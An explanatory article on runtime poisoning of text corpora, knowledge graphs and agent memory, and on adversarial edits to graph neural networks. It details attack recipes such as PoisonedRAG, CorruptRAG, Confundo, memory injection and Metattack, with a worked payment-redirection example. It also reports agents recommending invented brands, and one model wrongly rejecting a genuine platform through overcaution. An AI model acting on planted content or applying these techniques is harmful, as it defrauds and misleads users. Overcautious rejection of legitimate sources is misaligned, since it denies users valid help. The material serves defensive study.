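# Poisoning the documents, knowledge graphs and memories that AI agents consult

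## What agents look up, and where an attacker can write

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools between them, such as a web search, a database query or a payment form. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold plenty of general knowledge but not this week's price list or the terms of one firm's contracts, so the agent looks those up while it works. It can search a text corpus, a collection of passages that can range from a company's document folder to the open web. It can also query a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations, or consult agent memory, which holds records the agent wrote in earlier sessions.

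Anyone who can write to one of these stores can change what the agent says or does without touching the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups corpora, databases, memories and graphs together because content takes the same route from each of them to the answer. Software indexes material from outside, a search selects what looks relevant, and the system adds the selection to the model's input. The model then generates an answer, which the system delivers. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks that act mainly at the start of this route, by planting content before any search takes place.

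For example, an employee at a manufacturing firm might ask its AI purchasing agent which bank account a supplier, Harrow Castings, uses. The agent can consult a folder of payment policies and supplier letters, a knowledge graph of suppliers and their details, and its own memory of earlier purchases. The correct account ends in 2210, but an attacker wants the agent to give one ending in 9934.

The security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated a similar attack on Copilot, Microsoft's commercial office assistant, at the Black Hat security conference (Lazzaro, 2024, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*). The attacker sends an employee an email that passes off the attacker's bank details as those of a trusted company. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's details, Copilot can use the planted email as its source. The attacker needs no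 access to anyone's account. This was a proof of concept, and Lazzaro reports no evidence that criminals were using it widely. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has since added a case study on hijacking payments through Copilot, according to Zenity Labs, the research group at Bargury's company.

### Looking something up in text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a language model answer with passages fetched from an outside collection, the retrieval corpus, placed in its input. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the lookup in terms that most later attack papers share. Before any question arrives, an encoder (a neural network, usually much smaller than the language model) turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers standing for its meaning. Training has taught the encoder to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects.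 When a question comes in, an encoder turns that into a list of numbers too, and the retriever scores every passage $T$ against the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same network. Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The model receives the question along with the $k$ passages that have the highest scores, called the top-k.

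Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the employee's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A letter from Harrow Castings giving its account is at (0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.96. The firm's rule that staff must confirm any change of account by telephone is at (1.0, 0.0) and scores 0.80. The canteen menu, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. With $k = 2$, the model reads the letter and the rule. Now someone adds a forged notice worded so closely to the question that its embedding is also (0.8, 0.6). It scores 1.0, so the model reads the notice and the letter but no longer reads the telephone rule.

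The formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. On the open web, a search engine replaces the firm's own retriever and ranks results using different signals, but the agent still reads whatever ranks highest.

### Following triples in a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Harrow Castings, *has account*, account 2210). To answer the employee's question, the system matches the name in it to an entity and the information requested to a relation, then follows that relation to the entity at the other end. Some systems have a language model write the query in a formal language. Others collect every triple within a step or two of the named entity and paste them into the model's input as text.

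Longer questions require the query to follow several triples in sequence. If Harrow Castings has no account of its own, the query may go through (Harrow Castings, *subsidiary of*, Harrow Group) and then (Harrow Group, *has account*, account 2210). An attacker who alters the *subsidiary of* link can redirect the payment without changing the triple that holds the account number. A forged triple also doesn't need to rank highly for similarity, since the query returns everything that matches the pattern. Unless the graph's designers chose to record where each fact came from, the model has little to judge a triple by, because it has no letterhead, date or odd phrasing.

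GraphRAG uses a language model to turn the corpus into a knowledge graph, so people don't have to enter the triples by hand. Anyone who can write to the documents can therefore write to the graph indirectly.

### Writing a memory and fetching it back

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's short-term memory, which is the text in its current session, from its long-term memory, which persists after the session ends. Long-term memory can hold facts (Harrow Castings changed banks in May), experiences (the last payment to Harrow went through after a check against the graph) and procedures, which are steps that the agent loads and follows for similar tasks. Procedures are the most dangerous to corrupt because they direct what the agent does as well as informing it.

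A session in which the agent has memory runs through what Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, call a retrieve-interact-write cycle. The system fetches relevant memories and puts them in front of the new request, the agent does the task, and afterwards the system processes a record of the session and saves some version of it. In the notation of Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a session with input $U$ changes the memory bank $\mathcal{M}$ to

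$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U,\mathcal{M})$$

and the answer in a later session, with a new input $U'$, is

$$y = G(U',\, R(U',\mathcal{M}'))$$

where $W$ is the writing step, $R$ the retrieval step and $G$ the model. The document that the agent read in the earlier session appears nowhere in the second equation. Only what $W$ made of it remains.

Dash and colleagues list four things that can cause an agent to write to its memory. The agent may read text that contains an explicit instruction to remember something. The developer may have given it standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. The system may summarize the conversation because the session is ending or the input has reached its length limit. The agent may also turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases the model's judgment determines what is saved, and typically nothing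 checks the entry first.

Agents also vary in how they fetch memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three arrangements: ranking memories by embedding similarity, having a second language model pick the relevant ones, and placing every memory in the input. A memory system may store extracted facts, linked notes or a graph, so much of what applies to corpora and graphs applies here too. The difference is that the agent writes its own memory, so an attacker with no access to the store can still get something into it by putting text where the agent will read it. If the purchasing agent reads a forged email on Monday and notes that Harrow now uses account 9934, then on Thursday it finds the note among its own records, without the email it came from.

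### Stored, retrieved, acted on

For an attack on any store to succeed, the poison must enter the store, the lookup must return it for the right request, and the model must act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues set out all three conditions for memory. For text corpora, Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert passages and derive only the last two, which they call the "retrieval condition" and the "generation condition". *ToxicRAG* (2026), a later attack on text corpora, explicitly assumes that the attacker can insert passages and does not address which real deployments would let an attacker do this.

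The chance that an attack works is then a product of conditional rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{stored and retrieved})$$

Suppose an attacker sends the forged notice to 100 firms that run purchasing agents like this one, and it ends up in the policy folder at 80 of them. When an employee asks about Harrow's account, the retriever returns the notice at 70% of those 80 firms, or 56. The agent accepts it at half of those, so 28 firms get the wrong account number. The attack fails at the other 72 firms even though none of the three rates is below 50%. A defense that halves any one of the rates reduces the 28 to 14.

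Multiplying the three rates gives the exact end-to-end success rate if they all come from the same cases, but only an estimate if the stages are measured separately, as they often are. Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use separately from writing so that models that seldom stored the poison would still supply enough cases. For attacks whose goals concern an assistant's conversation, where the assistant writes its own memories and the later question is on the topic of the planted memory, multiplying the three rates for each of six models gives between 39% and 78%. This agrees fairly well with their own end-to-end figures, which run from 41.0% to 73.9%. The later request matters a great deal, since end-to-end success was 1% or less when the question was unrelated to the planted memory.

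The estimate breaks down when the storage and retrieval rates come from different versions of the poison, so we can't multiply the best storage rate from one attack by the best retrieval rate from another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks against four memory systems. Tuning the planted text so that searches would find it cut the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Searches found 93.1% of the poisons when the researchers placed the original text directly into the store, but 77.9% once the memory system had rewritten it.

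Yang and colleagues tested a basic, untuned poison on Mem0, a widely used memory system. The poison entered Mem0's memory in 60.8% of runs. It turned up in 56.7% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 13.9% of the tasks where it turned up, or 7.9% of all later tasks. The 56.7% already includes runs in which nothing was stored, so multiplying 7.9% by 60.8% would count those failures twice. Because an agent consults its memory repeatedly, the risk over a whole run is higher, and the attacker got what they wanted in at least one later task in 14.5% of runs.

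The field's main metric, the attack success rate (ASR), is hard to compare between papers. It is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met, but papers set that goal at different stages. Zou and colleagues measure the share of targeted questions that the system answers with the attacker's chosen answer, given that the poisoned passages are already in the corpus. Dash and colleagues count a success as soon as the false entry is in memory, so their average ASR of about 50% across two agents measures only how often the entry is stored. Yang and colleagues use the term only for the session in which the agent first reads the poison, before memory has played any part.

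### Who can write, and what they know

How likely the poison is to get into the store depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with the least access can only publish something, such as a web page, a hotel review or an email, and wait for an agent to come across it. *Conartist* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, includes these routes and a less obvious one, in which the attacker submits a record through an application's ordinary interface. If a firm lets suppliers enter their own details on a web portal, every supplier can write triples to the supplier graph this way.

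An attacker needs little more than an account on the wiki or folder to edit a shared document. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS and similar retrieval libraries, which search embeddings, do not track who owns a document or who may write one, so the surrounding system has to supply those checks. Public reference works are open to edits by design, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) considers a threat model realistic if the attacker can insert text but cannot read the rest of the collection or delete from it. Under that model, Harrow's genuine letter would stay in the folder and compete with the forgery.

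An attacker who can talk to an agent may be able to write to its memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, MINJA, which plants malicious records through ordinary queries alone. MINJA is mainly a danger where several users share one memory, because otherwise the attacker poisons only their own sessions.

Insiders and intruders who write to the database directly are at the top. AgentPoison, another attack in the survey by Lin and colleagues, assumes that kind of access and succeeds more than 80% of the time with poison making up under 0.1% of the store. Everything such an attacker writes is stored, a storage rate of 100%, so the result is a poor guide to how often a stranger with a web page could succeed.

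Attackers with the same access to a system can differ in how much they know about it. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the retriever or the model, and in the strictest versions cannot even send them test queries. A white-box attacker knows the parameters and can compute which wording will score highest. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. White-box access to a retriever can be realistic. Zou and colleagues note that ChatRTX, a RAG program from Nvidia, by default uses a retriever that anyone can download.

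The planted content can be a false fact, such as the wrong account number, or a hidden instruction, meaning text in a document that tells the agent to do something. Hidden instructions work because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains. Both are runtime poisoning, because the model reads the content while it works. Training-time poisoning instead plants content in the data from which a model learns its weights, so the attacker needs control over some of that data rather than over a document the agent will consult. One web page can do both if a developer's crawler collects it for training and an agent later finds it in a search.

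## Planting passages in a text corpus

The forged notice about Harrow Castings works for only one question at one firm. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, is a method for producing such passages for any question and any false answer. Many later attacks on text corpora borrow from it, and researchers test many defenses against it.

The attacker starts with a list of target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and picks a false answer $R_i$ for each. For every question the attacker can add $N$ passages to the corpus $\mathcal{D}$. If $\Gamma$ stands for everything added, the attacker's problem is

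$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the top-k passages retrieved for question $Q_i$ once the planted passages are in the corpus. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the ASR over the target questions.

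Solving this problem directly would require access to the corpus and the language model's weights, and Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither. They instead set two conditions for each planted passage. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank in the top k for its question, and the generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when that passage is its only context. Meeting the generation condition is easier than the real task, where genuine passages may also be retrieved, but a passage that fails alone is unlikely to succeed alongside genuine ones.

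The conditions can conflict because a passage identical to the question would outscore almost anything in the corpus but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two pieces joined end to end, $P = H \oplus I$, where $H$ gets the passage retrieved and $I$ contains the false information.

To produce $I$, the attacker asks a language model for about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker then gives this text to a model as its only context, asks the question, and starts again if the model doesn't give the false answer. GPT-4 needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

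The black-box version uses the question itself as $H$, since nothing resembles a question more closely than the question does. This costs no computation, although the copied question also makes the passages easier to detect. The white-box version computes $H$ from the retriever's parameters:

$$H = \arg\max_{H'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(H' \oplus I)\big)$$

The attack starts with the question and uses the encoder's gradients to choose the word swaps that raise the score most. This takes about 26 seconds per passage.

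Zou and colleagues tested both versions on three public sets of questions, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They picked 100 factual questions from each set, planted five passages per question and gave the model the top five retrieved passages. Across eight language models, the black-box version succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions and the white-box version on 74% to 99%, so knowing the retriever's parameters helped little here. An attack counted as a success if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, and the researchers got similar figures when they checked a portion of the responses by hand. PoisonedRAG is less effective against GraphRAG.

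The researchers also ran attacks that met only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, passages that only repeated the question filled the top five places every time but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. False statements without the question took about half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that combined the two took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, false statements succeeded every time even without the question.

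### Why five passages can beat millions

Five passages are about two millionths of the Natural Questions corpus. That share hardly matters, because the model never reads the corpus. It reads $k$ passages. Let $s_k(Q)$ be the score of the $k$-th best genuine passage for a question. A single planted passage $P$ reaches the model whenever

$$S(Q,P) > s_k(Q)$$

and the size of the corpus appears nowhere in this condition.

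In the Harrow Castings example, the agent reads the two highest-scoring passages, and the best genuine ones score 0.96 and 0.80. A forgery needs to score above 0.80 to be read. Adding a million more canteen menus that each score 0 would not change that threshold, but adding one more genuine letter from Harrow that scores 0.95 would raise it to 0.95. If the attacker plants two notices that both score 1.0, the agent reads only those notices.

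A bigger corpus protects a question only if it holds more good passages about that question, and there are often few. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five.

This is also a reason to discount the 90% figure. With five passages planted and five retrieved, almost all the text given to the model in Zou's tests was poisoned, leaving only the model's training to counter it. Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber the correct ones in the top-k. Planting that many takes more effort and makes the attack easier for a defender to notice.

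### Other ways to poison a corpus

Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to one passage per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is designed to discredit the genuine passages that appear alongside the planted one. The planted passage repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. An agent that finds two account numbers for Harrow should generally prefer the newer one, and CorruptRAG exploits that preference. In tests on three datasets, it had a higher success rate than the earlier attacks.

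A second version of CorruptRAG has a language model rewrite the passage as connected prose so that it also affects related questions. A passage aimed only at "Which account does Harrow use?" might leave the answer to "Is 2210 still Harrow's account?" correct, whereas a coherent story about a change of bank could make both answers wrong. *ToxicRAG* adds an invented chain of events, such as a discovery or a change of policy, to explain why the answer has changed.

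PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both require the attacker to anticipate the question. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who has the retriever's parameters doesn't need to do this to get passages retrieved. The attacker can compute universal adversarial passages, which a search returns for many unrelated questions. However, these passages are strings of meaningless characters, so they contain no information the model can use in its answer. When Zou and colleagues tested such passages on Natural Questions, the passages took 99% of the places in the top five but produced the attacker's answer for 1% of the questions.

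Phantom, a 2024 attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, plants a passage meant to be retrieved when a question contains a trigger word. If the trigger is "Harrow", one passage could affect questions the attacker never thought of, such as ones about invoices, delivery dates or bank details. According to Xu and colleagues, the passages can also contain commands, so the attacker can steer the model toward biased or harmful text instead of one fixed answer. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 describe attacks aimed at future questions or stored records that the attacker can't specify beforehand.

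Some attackers only want to stop the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues developed blocker documents, which make a RAG system refuse a legitimate question. Ordinary instructions to the model may make this easier. The system that *ToxicRAG* attacks, for instance, instructs its model to answer that it doesn't know when the retrieved passages lack the answer, so an attacker might get a refusal just by filling the top-k results with useless text. A refusal usually does less harm than a wrong account number, but it could still hide a product recall, and the person asking may never suspect an attack.

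### Chunks, rerankers and rival attackers

Zou and colleagues added each planted passage to the corpus whole, but real systems usually cut documents into chunks first. Many also use a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate chunk together with the question and scores it again more carefully.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added both steps. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. It stayed between 12% and 17% across six models and three datasets.

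Chunking can separate the copied question from the false statement, so that neither chunk meets both conditions. The smallest chunks in these tests were 128 characters, or around 20 words, which is too short for even PoisonedRAG's false statement. At that size, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document was only about a third as similar to the question as the whole document was. The reranker is a separate obstacle because it favors chunks that clearly answer the question over chunks whose embeddings are merely close to the question's.

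Nie and colleagues built an attack, CRCP, that overcomes these obstacles. It puts a complete false answer in every chunk and tunes the wording against a stand-in reranker. CRCP succeeded 92% of the time in the pipeline that had reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 13%. It is less clear which part of CRCP contributes most. Nie and colleagues credit the reranker tuning, but in their own tests the success rate fell further without the term that keeps each chunk coherent (to 43%) than without the tuning (to 56%).

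Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, assumed a weaker attacker who doesn't know the target system's settings and can't query it. They trained a small language model to write poison by rewarding it whenever a stand-in RAG system retrieved the text and gave the false answer. During training, they cut each text at a random point and scored it by whichever half did better, so the model learned to write text that still works when split into chunks. They also rewarded text that worked when the question was reworded.

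With Confundo, one planted text of at most 40 tokens (word pieces) succeeded on 88% of a set of questions about Harry Potter, against 54% for the best earlier attack. The target model was Llama 3 8B, but success stayed between 86% and 92% on other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the questions cut Confundo's success by only 7%, but cut that of the earlier attacks by 40% to 50%. This sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness in the older results, because few users will phrase a question exactly as the attacker did.

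Confundo also works on questions that have no correct answer. On a set of controversial topics, it raised one model's share of negative responses from 6% to 60%.

Reranking did little in Hu and colleagues' tests. Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time, and the runner-up's success rate barely changed. This seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, but a reranker can keep poison out only if it discards passages. Nie and colleagues used theirs to choose which chunks the model would see, while Hu and colleagues used theirs to reorder passages that the model was going to read anyway.

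Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the questions most worth attacking, such as which console to buy, attract several attackers who want different answers. Their benchmark, PoisonArena, sets two or more attack methods on the same question, each promoting a different false answer. It rotates the answers among the methods so that no method benefits from being given an easier one.

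When competing with rival passages, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG fell from 84% to 12% and the black-box version from 74% to 8%. GASLITE, an attack that uses the retriever's gradients to raise its passages in the ranking, fell only from 87% to 58%. PoisonedRAG fails mainly at the search stage, where rival passages displace its own from the top-k results.

To rank the methods, Chen and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attacker $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets

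$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

With fitted strengths of 1.69 for GASLITE and −0.23 for black-box PoisonedRAG, GASLITE should win about 87% of their encounters. Competition between attackers does little to help the user, who still gets a false answer whichever attack wins. It also gives Harrow's customers little protection, because few attackers are likely to be trying to redirect the same payment.

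### Web pages written for AI search

Many of these experiments use small or old models. Zou and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, still tested a poison detector on models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used PoisonedRAG's original five passages per question. The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from studies of web search.

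*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) explains that a web page meets the retrieval condition by ranking high in a search engine's results. To meet the generation condition, attackers can use generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that AI-generated answers feature them.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results and replaced either the first result or the first three with invented pages that promoted a chosen product or service. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended that product or service. The success rate, averaged over all kinds of attack, was 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Google's Gemini 3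 Flash.

Instructions hidden in a page's code succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. Fake evidence worked far more often, with success rates of 14% for a page from an invented institution, 25% for a set of pages that agreed with one another, and 37% for a chain of pages that cited one another. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one promotional page to 55% with two and 77% with three, as long as the pages appeared to come from different sources. Repeating the same page made almost no difference.

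A model that resists one kind of false recommendation may accept another. When asked which add-on an AI agent should install, and given three invented sources, GPT-5.4-mini accepted a made-up add-on in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it also wrongly rejected a genuine agent platform, OpenClaw, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases where there was no attack.

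*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents that could run several searches and choose which pages to open. The agents searched a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers added 770 pages praising invented brands. The table shows how often an agent's final answer described an invented brand favorably, counting only cases in which the agent had come across one.

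| Agent | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

These rates are much higher than those Chen, Ren and colleagues found for other Claude and GPT models. Bi and colleagues' looser criterion, which counts even a remark that a brand is worth considering, probably explains part of the gap. The two studies show that recent models still have the problem, but not that newer models are worse, because the models and tasks also differ.

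Part of the problem was that the agents rarely checked what they read. Under ordinary instructions, when they came across a suspicious brand, they looked it up and found new, independent evidence only about 2% of the time. A warning about poisoned pages raised this to 17%. The warning also roughly halved Claude Opus 4.8's rate for claims inside guides and reviews, from 38.6% to 19.6%, but GPT-5.6-sol hardly improved. Reasoning before answering helped both models tested this way, lowering Kimi K3's overall rate from 47.8% to 38.1%.

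Neither team put fake pages on the live web. Chen, Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker's page ranks high, and Bi and colleagues count only the cases in which an agent encountered the poison. Their figures therefore estimate how often a model acts on poison it has found, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower.

One field test used the live web. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet, according to a South China Morning Post report that Bi and colleagues cite. Bi and colleagues don't establish whether the chatbots found the pages through live search or had learned from them in training. Live search is more likely, because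 training would have required a developer to collect the fake pages, train a model on them and release it before the investigators asked their question.

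## How small changes to a graph mislead graph-learning models

The purchasing agent's query follows the links in the supplier graph. Other systems use a machine-learning model to draw conclusions from the whole graph, such as which firms look fraudulent or which links are missing. Researchers have attacked these models since 2018, mostly through structural perturbations, which add or delete nodes or edges to change what a system infers. They have measured how much damage a given number of edits can do, and found that a defense can easily look stronger than it is.

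### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) labels each node in a graph using the node's own data and its neighbors' data. It combines the two by message passing, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, write as

$$x'_u = \phi\Big(x_u,\ \bigoplus\big(\{x_v : v \in \mathcal{N}_u\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_u$ is the list of numbers describing node $u$, and $\mathcal{N}_u$ is the set of its neighbors. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the neighbors' numbers regardless of order, for instance by averaging them. The function $\phi$, typically a small neural network, merges the result with the node's own numbers. The model usually repeats this for a few rounds and then gives each node a label.

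Suppose a model screens five firms for fraud. Each firm starts with a single number, which is negative if its records look suspicious. For simplicity, the model runs one round, in which $\phi$ adds half of the firm's own number to half of its partners' mean. The model labels a firm fraudulent if the result is below zero. Firm A, a fraudulent supplier, trades only with B. A then registers a trading link with D, a respected firm.

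| Firm | Own number | Partners at first | Result before | Result after linking A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | B | −0.30 | **+0.05** |
| B | −0.4 | A, C | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| C | −0.6 | B | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| D | 1.0 | E | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.8 | D | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The new link makes A look genuine, although no firm's records have changed. If A had three partners at −0.4 instead of one, the same link would leave it at −0.125, and the model would still flag it.

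With two rounds, a node's result also depends on its neighbors' neighbors, so an attacker can change the node's label by editing an edge that doesn't touch it.

### Editing the graph before or after training

The attacker's problem is easiest to state with an adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. The attacker may change at most $B$ entries, and looks for the edited matrix $\tilde A$ that makes the model most wrong about a target node $v$:

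$$\max_{\tilde A:\ \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le B}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X)_v,\ y_v\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN with weights $\theta$, $X$ is the nodes' own data, $y_v$ is the target's true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. The expression $\|\tilde A - A\|_0$ counts the entries where $\tilde A$ and $A$ differ. An undirected edge fills two entries, so papers that count edges write $2B$.

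An attacker can't try every possible set of edits, because a graph with 2,810 nodes allows about 3.9 million single edits and nearly 8 trillion pairs. Most attacks therefore use the gradient, which estimates how much each possible edit would raise the loss.

In an evasion attack, the graph changes after training, so $\theta$ is fixed. In a poisoning attack, the graph changes first and the developer then trains the model on it. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write this as the same maximization with $\theta$ replaced by

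$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X),\ y\big)$$

This makes poisoning a two-level problem. To judge an edit, the attacker must first work out what weights the developer would get by training on the edited graph, then how wrong the resulting model would be.

Graph researchers use "poisoning" to mean training-time poisoning, which can confuse readers who know the work on agents. Their term "evasion" is closer to runtime poisoning. Poisoning and evasion overlap in practice because many GNNs train on the same graph whose nodes they label.

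### Nettack, Metattack and larger graphs

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which attacks one node at a time. Nettack trains a stand-in for the GNN that is simple enough for the attacker to compute exactly how each edit changes the stand-in's score for the target. It makes the best edit and repeats until it reaches a set limit. It can change a node's own data as well as its edges, but it rejects edits that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have few links and how many have a lot.

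The main test graph was Cora-ML, which has 2,810 research papers joined by 7,981 citation links. The model has to identify each paper's topic. Nettack could make as many edits as the target paper had links, plus two. The researchers retrained the GNN after the edits, and the share of targets it labeled correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Adding random links to papers on other topics only lowered it to 61%.

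That budget is tiny compared with the whole graph but large for a single target. The average paper in Cora-ML has between five and six links, so the attacker could cut all of them and still have edits left. Indirect attacks, which could only edit five of the target's neighbors, did much worse, and the GNN still labeled 67% of targets correctly. Partial knowledge of the graph limited attackers less, since direct attacks did significant damage when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, though indirect attackers needed to see about 75%.

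A year later, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which aims to lower a model's accuracy on all nodes at once. Metattack tackles the two-level problem directly. It trains a stand-in model for 100 steps, then works backward through those steps to score each edge by its effect on the final loss. It flips the edge with the highest score and repeats the process.

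Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges, or about 400, raised the GNN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On a network of political blogs, the error rate rose from 6.4% to 22.5%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the GNN became less accurate than a simple model that ignored the links.

Zügner and Günnemann then swapped weights between models trained on the clean Cora-ML graph and models trained on a poisoned version with 25% of its edges modified. A GNN with clean weights was 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. With weights learned from the poisoned graph, it was 52% accurate even on the clean graph. Metattack works by corrupting training, so the same edits would barely affect a model that was already trained.

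Early attacks were limited to small graphs because they had to store a number for every possible edge. For a graph of 111 million papers, those numbers would take up 49 petabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with an attack called PR-BCD, which searches a random block of possible edges, keeps the promising ones, replaces the rest with a fresh sample and repeats. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same search to poisoning.

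Geisler and colleagues also noticed that attacks using the usual loss wasted edits on nodes the model already misclassified. Losses that focused on nodes near the decision boundary could double the damage.

On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model gets without the graph. That is more than a million edges, which few outsiders could change unnoticed. The attacks on single nodes are more worrying. In the graph of 111 million papers, these attacks succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker could change a quarter as many links as the target had. A defense that replaces the mean of the neighbors' values with a kind of median, which extreme values affect less, cut the success rate to about 30%.

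### Defenses that failed against informed attackers

By 2022, researchers had published dozens of defenses for GNNs. Many relied on a property that distinguishes false edges from real ones. For example, Nettack tends to link nodes that have little in common, so Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. SVD-GCN keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix, because Nettack's edits mostly show up in the fine detail.

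Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 defenses and found that almost none of the developers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Most had taken graph edits designed to fool an ordinary GNN and applied them to the defended one, which tests whether the defense stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

The researchers chose seven popular defenses of different types and designed attacks for each. If a defense filters edges, the attacker can search only edges that the filter would let through. If a component blocks the gradient, the attacker can use a smoother approximation during the search, then test the edits against the full defense. An initial attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour of work, and one on SVD-GCN took three days.

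The defenses' measured robustness fell by 40%, averaged over a range of attack budgets. Almost half of them did worse than a GNN with no defense, and most of the others made little difference. Changing 2% of the edges cut SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. Deleting edges worked especially well against GNNGuard, because it gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes but can't restore missing links.

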